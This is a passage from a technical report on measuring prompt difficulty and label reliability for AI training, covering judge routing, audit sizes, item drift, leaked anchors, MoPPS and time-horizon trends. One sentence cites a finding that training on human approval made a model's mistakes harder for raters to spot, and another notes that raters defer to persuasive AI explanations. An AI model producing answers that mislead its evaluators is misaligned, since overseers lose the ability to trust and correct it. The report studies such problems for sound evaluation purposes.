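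*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites evidence that such guarantees fail when the data change, unless the developer verifies them again. The remedies it lists include weighted methods, which give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new ones. Suppose that medical questions make up 10% of 500 calibration cases but 50% of the new cases. Each medical case then gets a weight of 5 and every other case a weight of 0.56, which makes the estimate about as precise as one from 180 unweighted cases. Weighting cannot help with a kind of prompt that is missing from the calibration set until people label some examples of it.

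### Computing effort and human effort

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied routing during reinforcement learning. Its fast judge was a small model trained on 6,766 human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. When it was uncertain, a slower reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, decided instead.

A label may be uncertain because people are divided about the pair, in which case a stronger judge adds little. It may also be uncertain because the pair is unlike anything in the training data, in which case a stronger judge may well help. One router uses only the second kind of uncertainty, which it measures by how far a pair is from the training data.

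On RM-Bench, a test with misleading differences in style, the fast judge was right 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 88.1%. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number of pairs were sent at random. The trained model benefited less, scoring 28.1% on Arena-Hard without routing, 29.8% when the router sent 18% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1, and 28.5% when about as many were sent at random. With fewer random pairs, the score fell below 28.1%, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

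This routing saves computing but not human labels, because nobody rated any pairs during training. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people as a future step. The 18% came to 21,363 pairs in a small training run, and people would need about 356 hours to label them at one minute each. People could label such pairs afterwards to improve the fast judge, but they could hardly keep up with the training.

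*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about human effort. The team built reward models from 26 million comparisons, of which people had verified fewer than 500,000, or under 2%. Each pair took an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70, so the human labels cost at most $350,000. People may have verified far fewer than 500,000 pairs, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

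The developers used the human labels to train a reward model and as examples for AI judges, which labelled further pairs. They looked for pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong and had the AI judges label them. In the final stage, reward models and AI judges filtered tens of millions of pairs without human help.

In an experiment on the first round of this process, filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. A small number of human labels also made the automatic work more useful, as showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added another 0.9 points.

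The human labels also depended on AI. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes from AI models on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. The price of $0.10 to $0.70 therefore pays for the judgement of a person with a good deal of machine help, and is too low to pay for a doctor's judgement.

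The hardest cases did not go to people either. The team prioritized pairs that AI models had marked as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded those an annotator could not decide on. This is a sensible way to get clean training data cheaply, but the resulting reward model learns little from people about the hardest cases.

### Cases that ordinary raters cannot judge

Escalating a case helps only if the next judge is better at that kind of case. In the previous section's example, ordinary raters were worse than the automatic judge on summaries like those for prompt C. The developer then has to find an expert, make the task easier or help the raters.

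An expert should judge prompt D, the medical question. A plausible wrong dose may convince all the ordinary raters, so it is risky to wait until they disagree before asking a doctor. It is safer to send the doctor every question about doses, or a random share if there are too many. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also found pairs that only specialists could judge, but they did not pay for experts and regarded AI models with search tools as the only practical option.

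Splitting the task suits prompt C better. AISI describes the general aim as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. A rater can check one claim from a summary against one passage of the report much more easily than they can check the whole summary. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people similarly checked single sentences, partly because trustworthy labels were easier to get for sentences than for whole answers.

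The verdicts on individual claims must still be combined into a verdict on the whole summary. If a summary contains 20 true claims and a rater judges each correctly 95% of the time, the rater will wrongly reject at least one claim in 64% of such summaries. Rechecking the rejected claims would remove most of these false alarms. Checking claims one at a time also won't show whether the summary left out the report's main finding, so someone must check for omissions separately.

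The third option is AI assistance. For each sentence, the AI fact-checker in *Human-AI Complementarity* made 50 attempts to search the web, select evidence and give a verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict. Alone, it was right on 87.7% of sentences. When people decided the 280 sentences (of 1,918) with a confidence of 0.62 or less, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The researchers picked 0.62 because it worked best on these same sentences, so this may slightly overstate the gain, but a range of other thresholds also improved accuracy.

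People were right on about 30 more of the 280 sentences than the AI was, but this took an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, or roughly 50 ratings for each additional correct label.

The researchers then tested ten forms of assistance on the uncertain sentences. Showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. The AI was less accurate than unaided people on these sentences, so raters who followed its verdicts would have done worse than with no help. Showing only the search results and selected quotations worked better, because it helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

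As raters became more practised, even the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that pushed raters towards a verdict became harmful. A developer therefore needs to keep comparing assisted raters with unassisted ones on answers whose correct labels are known.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the extreme case, in which raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation always defer to the AI. The developer would then pay for human labels that contain only the AI's opinion. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make a first decision before seeing it. Requiring that first decision takes longer but leaves a record of what the person thought without help.

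### Errors that look easy

Confidence routing cannot catch a judge's confident mistakes. In the fact-checking results, the AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, and about 111 of these errors were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so, more than half, were among the 1,638 sentences on which the AI was confident, so no person would have checked them.

These mistakes also distort difficulty estimates. If an automatic judge confidently accepts wrong doses, prompt D gets a high success rate and looks easy both to answer and to judge. The developer then assigns it fewer human ratings, so people are less likely to catch the mistake. Training on the judge's verdicts also rewards the wrong answers it accepts.

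Adding a second judge helps less than it seems to. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of accept-or-reject verdicts, and the developer keeps a label when they agree. If their errors are independent, only 1.2% of the kept labels are wrong. If half of each judge's errors are shared, 5.6% are wrong. Judges built on similar models or trained on similar data are likely to share many errors.

The Skywork experiments give some evidence of this. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used two older reward models from the same series to decide which existing labels to keep. People agreed with 69% of one model's choices and 72% of the other's. Combining the two gave 71%, no better than the second model alone. The models had different base models, so the similarity may come from their training data, but the experiment was not designed to separate these causes.

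### How large a random audit should be

To find mistakes that the judge makes with high confidence, people have to check a random sample of the cases it marked as easy. Checking the cases with the lowest confidence instead, or those on which two judges disagree, would miss these mistakes.

The size of the audit is calculated in the same way as for a prompt that the model fails on every try. An audit of 300 easy cases with no errors shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among the easy cases is at most about 1%, because at a 1% error rate the chance of seeing no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

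| Errors found in 300 checks | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |

The number of checks an audit needs barely depends on the number of labels. 300 checks without an error are enough to bound the error rate at about 1%, whether there are ten thousand labels or ten million. But 1% of ten million is still 100,000 wrong labels, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error. In the fact-checking example, about 7.6% of the AI's confident verdicts were wrong, so 300 checks would have found around 23 errors.

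An audit that finds no errors can still miss a high error rate in a small category. If 5% of the easy cases are dose questions, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them, and finding no errors in those 15 only shows that their error rate is below 18%. The developer should therefore run a separate audit of 300 cases for each category where an error could do serious harm.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every error. For D the auditor has to be a doctor, and for C someone with time to read the report. Even experts may lose concentration because nearly everything in an audit of easy cases is fine, a problem that AISI raises for human auditors in general. Planting errors in the audit can measure how many the auditor misses. If the auditor catches 60% of the planted errors and finds no real ones in 300 checks, the bound on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

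### Whose preferences lose out

When the label is a preference, an AI judge may predict some people's choices much better than others'. Ding, Gao and colleagues studied this in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) using personas, which are written profiles of imaginary people. A small model predicted which of two answers each persona would prefer, and the researchers could replace 20% of its predictions with the correct labels. They scored the labels from 0 to 100, where 100 means every label matches the persona's preference with certainty. The table averages their results over four collections of personas.

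| Source of labels | Average persona | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| 20% correct labels, chosen at random | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| 20% correct labels, where the AI was most uncertain | 86.5 | 82.2 |
| 20% correct labels, chosen by the paper's method | 90.1 | 87.4 |

Routing by uncertainty raised the average by 1.2 points over random choice but barely helped the worst-served tenth. This may be the same problem again, since routing by uncertainty misses cases where the model is confident but wrong about a person's preferences.

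The paper's method uses three other, mostly much larger models to estimate where the small model is wrong. It can also give extra weight to personas whose preferences the labels represent badly. Most of the improvement seems to come from the better error estimates, because the extra weight alone raised the score of the worst-served tenth by less than 0.3 points. By contrast, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the personas raised that group's score by 9 to 10 points, but it used over a third of the budget and lowered both the average score and the score of the worst-served tenth.

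The personas and their preferences were synthetic, so the study cannot show which real people lose out or by how much. But other routing methods could have a similar effect. Jung and colleagues define the human preference as the majority's choice, so a judge can meet its target even if it always ignores minority preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their annotation rules may miss minority preferences.

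An audit can check for this if the developer knows which groups matter and members of each group judge the labels made on their behalf. A group that makes up a tenth of a 300-case audit contributes only about 30 cases, and even if its members object to none of them, up to 9.5% of its labels could be wrong.

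## How difficulty estimates go out of date as models improve

Suppose an item has difficulty b = 1 and an AI model's ability rises from 0 to 2. Its success rate on the item then rises from 0.27 to 0.73 under the Rasch model. The old difficulty value is still right, so the developer only needs to update the estimate of the model's ability. But the success rate would rise by the same amount if ability stayed at 0 and b fell from 1 to −1. A change in b is called item parameter drift, and it makes the old difficulty value wrong.

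An item can become easier for a model that has trained on it or on a discussion of its solution. A new tool can also make an item easier, as web search does for a question about an obscure fact. An item's measured difficulty can also change when the developer corrects the answer key or replaces the automatic judge, because the same answers may then get different scores.

When a model's ability rises, a few dozen answers are enough to predict its success on a whole bank of items, but the developer has to remeasure any item whose difficulty has drifted.

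### Linking two calibrations

A success rate on one item cannot distinguish the two changes, but a set of anchor items can. Each calibration has its own origin and unit, so the developer first converts the new difficulties to the old scale:

b(old scale) = A × b(new scale) + B

A is the standard deviation of the anchors' old difficulties divided by that of their new ones. B is the anchors' old mean minus A times their new mean. Dividing a new discrimination by A converts it to the old scale. In this invented example, the new calibration models are on average 1.5 units stronger than the old ones and half as spread out, so A = 0.5 and B = 1.5.

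| Item | Old difficulty | New difficulty | New difficulty on the old scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Anchor 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Anchor 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt B | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Another problem | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Prompt B's difficulty estimate fell from 2 to −1 mostly because the scale changed. After conversion, the prompt is still one unit easier than before, which suggests drift.

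Difficulty estimates are noisy, so some items will seem to drift by chance. In their study of translated questions, Dhar and colleagues compared each item's anchor-corrected shift with its standard error and limited the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%. A developer can use the same test to compare two dates instead of two languages.

Anchors also stop working when they become too easy for the models. On an anchor with difficulty b = 2, a model of ability 5 succeeds 95% of the time and a model of ability 6 succeeds 98% of the time, so it takes about 300 answers from each to tell them apart. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) handles this by generating new items near the stronger model's level and placing them on the existing scale.

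### When the anchors leak

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends holding the anchors' parameters constant and changing other items over time, partly because test-takers may remember old ones. But the anchors are old items too. Suppose a new model is one unit more able than the last and has trained on all the anchors, making each one unit easier for it. The linking formula treats the anchors' difficulty as fixed, so the model's estimated gain is two units. Every item that did not leak then seems one unit harder than before.

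If only one of four anchors leaks, the error is a quarter as large as when all four leak, and the leaked anchor stands out from the other three. If all four leak, none stands out. It is suspicious when all the other items suddenly seem harder, since items rarely become harder, but the developer cannot prove from the answers alone that the anchors are at fault. The developer therefore needs some anchors that have never left its own servers.

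A developer can store an old AI model and give it the same test again years later, a check that human testing lacks.

| What happened | Stored old model on the item | New model on the item |
|---|---|---|
| Ability rose | Same as before | Better, in line with private items |
| The item leaked | Same as before | Better than private items predict |
| The key or judge changed | Different | Different |
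| A new tool arrived | Different, if it can use the tool | Different |

The old model cannot have learned from a later leak, so any change in its score beyond sampling noise must come from the test conditions. This check works only with fixed weights or a dated version that the provider does not change.

### Do human labels last longer?

If labels from models go out of date, labels from people might seem safer. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) reached roughly this conclusion in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* by following a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through GRPO training. They saved the model after every training step and fitted linear probes to its activations to predict two sets of difficulty labels. One set came from people's results on AMC competition problems, and the other came from many language models' results on GSM8K grade-school problems.

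As the model's accuracy on a separate mathematics test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%, the AMC probes held steady or improved, while the GSM8K probes got worse by up to 50% in the early and middle layers. After removing the general trend over training, Lugoloobi and Russell found that accuracy tended to be higher when the AMC probes were better and lower when the GSM8K probes were better. They suggest that human labels provide a stable signal that reinforcement learning strengthens, while labels derived from models become misaligned as models improve.

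The experiment cannot support that comparison, because the two sets of labels belong to different problems. AMC problems vary widely in topic, and the later probe study found that vocabulary alone predicts much of their difficulty. GSM8K problems are much more alike. The training problems also came from a competition dataset, so training may have improved the model's representation of competition mathematics while weakening its representation of simple word problems, regardless of who supplied the labels.

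The evidence is also weaker than the reported significance suggests. It comes from one training run, and neighbouring checkpoints are too similar to count as independent observations.

Even if the result holds, a probe's accuracy measures only how easily a label can be read from the activations. A developer needs to know whether the label still predicts which problems the model fails. The GSM8K labels were averages over other models, so they never described this one. A better test would give the same problems both kinds of label, follow both through several training runs, and compare them with fresh success rates at each checkpoint.

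Human labels stay the same, but they can become a worse guide to difficulty as a model changes. This happened in the later probe study when reasoning effort increased.

### Tracking success rates during training

A developer who trains with GRPO already gets fresh evidence about difficulty, because the model answers each selected prompt several times. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, use these answers to keep a running estimate for every prompt. Their method, Model Predictive Prompt Selection (MoPPS), starts each prompt with one imaginary success (α = 1) and one imaginary failure (β = 1). After the model gets s of k answers right, the update is

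α(new) = λα + (1 − λ) + s

β(new) = λβ + (1 − λ) + (k − s)

and the estimated success rate is α/(α + β). The factor λ controls how much old evidence counts. At λ = 1, all answers count equally, however old they are. At λ = 0, only the latest group counts. Suppose that the model gets two of eight answers to prompt B right, and then improves and gets six of eight right in each of the next two groups.

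| Group | Correct | Estimate, λ = 1 | Estimate, λ = 0.5 | Estimate, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 8 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Forgetting quickly keeps the estimate current but makes it depend heavily on eight noisy answers. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, λ = 0.5 worked better than either extreme. On competition mathematics, where the model changed more slowly, Qu and colleagues used λ = 1.

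MoPPS chooses prompts by drawing a random value from each candidate's Beta distribution, which describes how likely each success rate is given the prompt's α and β, and taking the prompts whose values are closest to 0.5. A prompt with an uncertain success rate has a wide distribution, so MoPPS sometimes chooses it even when its estimated rate is far from 0.5.

Qu and colleagues compared MoPPS with random selection and with dynamic sampling, which generates answers to extra prompts and discards the prompts whose answers all get the same score. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

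| Method | Answers generated | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 737,000 | 48.6% |
| Dynamic sampling | 2,933,000 | 52.0% |
| MoPPS | 737,000 | 51.8% |

MoPPS needed 22% to 25% as many answers as dynamic sampling on mathematics and Countdown, and 39% to 42% as many on geometry. It generated the same number of answers as random selection but produced better models.

In another experiment, Qu and colleagues measured every prompt's difficulty once before training and never updated the estimates. Prompt selection worked well early on, but the estimates became less and less correlated with the true success rates, and the model's accuracy fell behind.

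The paper also proves a bound on the estimation error, but the bound is too loose to give much reassurance. Applied repeatedly, it settles above 0.5 for any λ below 1, whereas guessing 0.5 for every prompt would never be off by more than 0.5. The case for MoPPS therefore depends on the experiments.

MoPPS updates its estimate for a prompt only after selecting that prompt, so old results on neglected prompts keep their full weight. After the model fails a prompt eight times in eight tries, the chance that MoPPS draws a success rate above 0.3 for it is only 4%, and that chance stays the same until the prompt is selected again, however much the model improves. A developer could fix this by letting every prompt's success and failure counts shrink back towards their starting values of 1 as training goes on.

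The update also needs scored answers. For prompt D, the medical question, a developer could use verdicts that doctors give for other reasons, but most prompts would go a long time between updates.

### How soon "half the time" expires

The rate at which models improve on timed tasks gives a rough idea of how long a difficulty label stays accurate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation METR, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

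To turn this into a success rate, the developer has to know how steeply success falls with task length. If a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its horizon, each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.6 to the log-odds of success on a given task.

| Months later | Doublings | Success rate on a task that started at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 7.2 | 2 | 0.77 |
| 10.8 | 3 | 0.86 |
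| 14.4 | 4 | 0.92 |

If a label of "half the time" means a success rate of 40% to 60%, it goes out of date after about two and a half months. If it only means "useful for GRPO", it lasts much longer, since about half of all groups of eight samples would still contain both successes and failures after 14 months. Labels at the ends of the scale also last longer, since one doubling raises a success rate of 0.95 only to 0.97, and one of 0.05 only to 0.09.

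These dates apply to a developer who moves to each new leading model. Success rates stay the same if the model does, but they can change much faster while a model is being trained. In Lugoloobi and Russell's experiment, 43 training steps raised performance from 64.7% to 76.2%, a gain of nearly 0.6 in log-odds, which is about as much as one doubling.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, a developer could therefore misjudge by about four months the date on which models succeed at a task half the time.

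Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent an equal gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A horizon can therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes with only a small gain in ability. Difficulty labels would go out of date slowly in that range. Leading models are now well past it, but small models in training may not be.

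The difficulty of a developer's own prompts may also change more slowly than that of METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's real work. The horizon on real work also grew more slowly between June and October. The safest course is to measure the rate of change directly by giving two successive models the same hundred prompts.

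The table also assumes that a single rising ability increases success on every task. Over the years, the largest gains have moved from easy tasks to hard ones. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, found that a Rasch model with a single rising ability reproduces most of this pattern in METR's data, so most of it can be explained without drift in the difficulty of hard tasks. For example, on an item with a fixed difficulty of b = 3, a rise in ability from 0 to 2 adds 22 percentage points to the success rate, and a rise from 2 to 4 adds 46.

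Meng and colleagues then looked for a remaining effect in 1,055 competitive programming problems that 66 models had attempted. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone and used it to predict success on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024 did better than predicted by about 0.40 in log-odds, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. At the rate assumed above, this equals about two and a half months of progress, so labels on hard problems may go out of date a little early.

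This test excluded agent benchmarks because newer models usually run with newer scaffolds. Without results for old models in the new scaffolds, nobody can tell whether an improvement came from the model or the scaffold.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, a scale that ran out

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Mathematicians spent weeks on some of the problems. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved.

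The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, after an audit, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Correcting a key is item parameter drift, so it could explain part of the rise. At launch, models had solved only three problems across all their attempts. Even if all three were among the 31 that Epoch left unchanged, models had solved only 10% of the sound problems, so faulty keys cannot explain the low starting score. They could have limited later scores, because if correct answers to all 19 faulty problems had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62%.

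Once a model solves nearly all the problems in a set, the set is of little use for measuring the next model. Astra's success rate on the 43 problems is 97.6%, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a slightly better model would look the same. Astra's results also can't be used to rank the problems by difficulty. Only weaker models' results provide that ranking, which is a reason to keep those results.

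Epoch has since added a harder test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) describes it as 68 significant problems that were still open in August 2026. Astra solved two of them. The two tests are hard to place on one scale, because a model that solves 98% of one and 3% of the other provides little information about either. Linking them would require problems of intermediate difficulty.

Measuring how much human effort such problems take is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Problems with machine-checkable proofs, like the new Epoch set, avoid the cost of judging answers but don't provide a measure of how difficult they are for people.

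### Does judging become easier or harder?

Solving difficulty falls as models improve. Judging difficulty can fall, stay the same or rise, depending on the task and on which mistakes the developer counts. It stays the same for prompt A, the arithmetic problem, because comparing two numbers is still as easy. In an example with invented figures for prompt D, the later model makes fewer mistakes but the remaining ones are harder to spot, so the measures move in opposite directions. Wen and colleagues found that mistakes became harder to spot after training on human approval.

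| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 40% | 5% |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 20% | 60% |
| Good answers that raters reject | 10% | 10% |
| Verdicts that are mistaken | 14% | 12.5% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 13% | 3% |
| Rejected answers that are good | 16% | 83% |

Raters make slightly fewer mistakes overall, but they miss three times as large a share of the wrong answers. Most of the answers they reject are now correct, so training on those rejections would mostly discourage good answers. A developer who tracked only the overall error rate would not see either problem.

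Raters can also change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change. On average, 17.1% of these votes were "Both are bad", and for the same pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same person, as far as network addresses can identify one. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

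Yet in 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change. People could tell the better answer from the worse one as well as before, but fewer answers satisfied them. The difficulty of comparing unchanged models therefore seems to have stayed the same. Accept-or-reject verdicts depend on a standard that rises over time, so an unchanged model appears to get worse.

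Chen and colleagues cannot say whether voters raised their threshold or became better judges by noticing more flaws. Voters' prompts may also have become harder in ways that the topic and difficulty labels miss. The researchers could not check this because their data did not include the prompts.

The effect was large enough to hide progress. An average model from August 2024 had an expected score of about 78% against one from May 2023, but the overall share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%. A developer tracking the acceptance rate of summaries like those for prompt C could likewise conclude that the model had stopped improving.

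Frozen references can remove most of this drift. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's harshness from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer can go further and store the answers themselves. Suppose raters accepted 80% of the stored answers last year and now accept 74% of them, while they accept 85% of a new model's answers. The log-odds of acceptance for the stored answers have fallen by 0.34, and adding 0.34 to the new model's log-odds gives it an acceptance rate of about 89% by last year's standard.

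### What to measure again, and when

Success rates need to be measured again when the model changes, while raters' standards can shift even if the model stays the same. The schedule below therefore updates most estimates after specific events and rechecks raters' standards on set dates.

| Estimate | What to measure again | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, with an answer key | Re-sample eight answers to each of 100 fixed prompts | A new model or major checkpoint |
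| Item difficulties | Run new models on private anchors, and stored models on the changed items | A new calibration, or a change of key, judge or tools |
| Raters' standards | Re-rate a stored set of answers, mixed into ordinary work | Every month, and any change of raters or instructions |
| Raters' missed errors | Have experts judge about 200 fresh answers that raters have also judged | A new model, or training on the raters' verdicts |
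| Automatic judge's threshold | Re-label a calibration set and audit a random sample of confident verdicts | A new judge, or a new model writing the answers |
| Difficulty for people | Collect new human attempts | A different group of people, or new tools for them |

The 100 fixed prompts measure the average change in success rate to within about 5 percentage points. If the average has changed by more than that, the developer should re-sample every prompt whose last estimated success rate was between about 0.1 and 0.9, where success rates change fastest. Prompts that the model always failed need a smaller random check, because a few may have become solvable and the developer has no other way to find out. Prompts that it always solved can wait, unless a mistake on them would be dangerous.

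For prompts C and D, the developer can use the expert's 200 verdicts to estimate the new model's success rate, with a standard error of at most 3.5 points, and to see which wrong answers the ordinary raters accepted. At an error rate of 5%, 200 verdicts are enough to notice that raters miss most wrong answers, but not to measure a change from 50% to 60%. The developer can get a more precise figure by adding planted errors, provided they resemble the new model's mistakes rather than the old one's.
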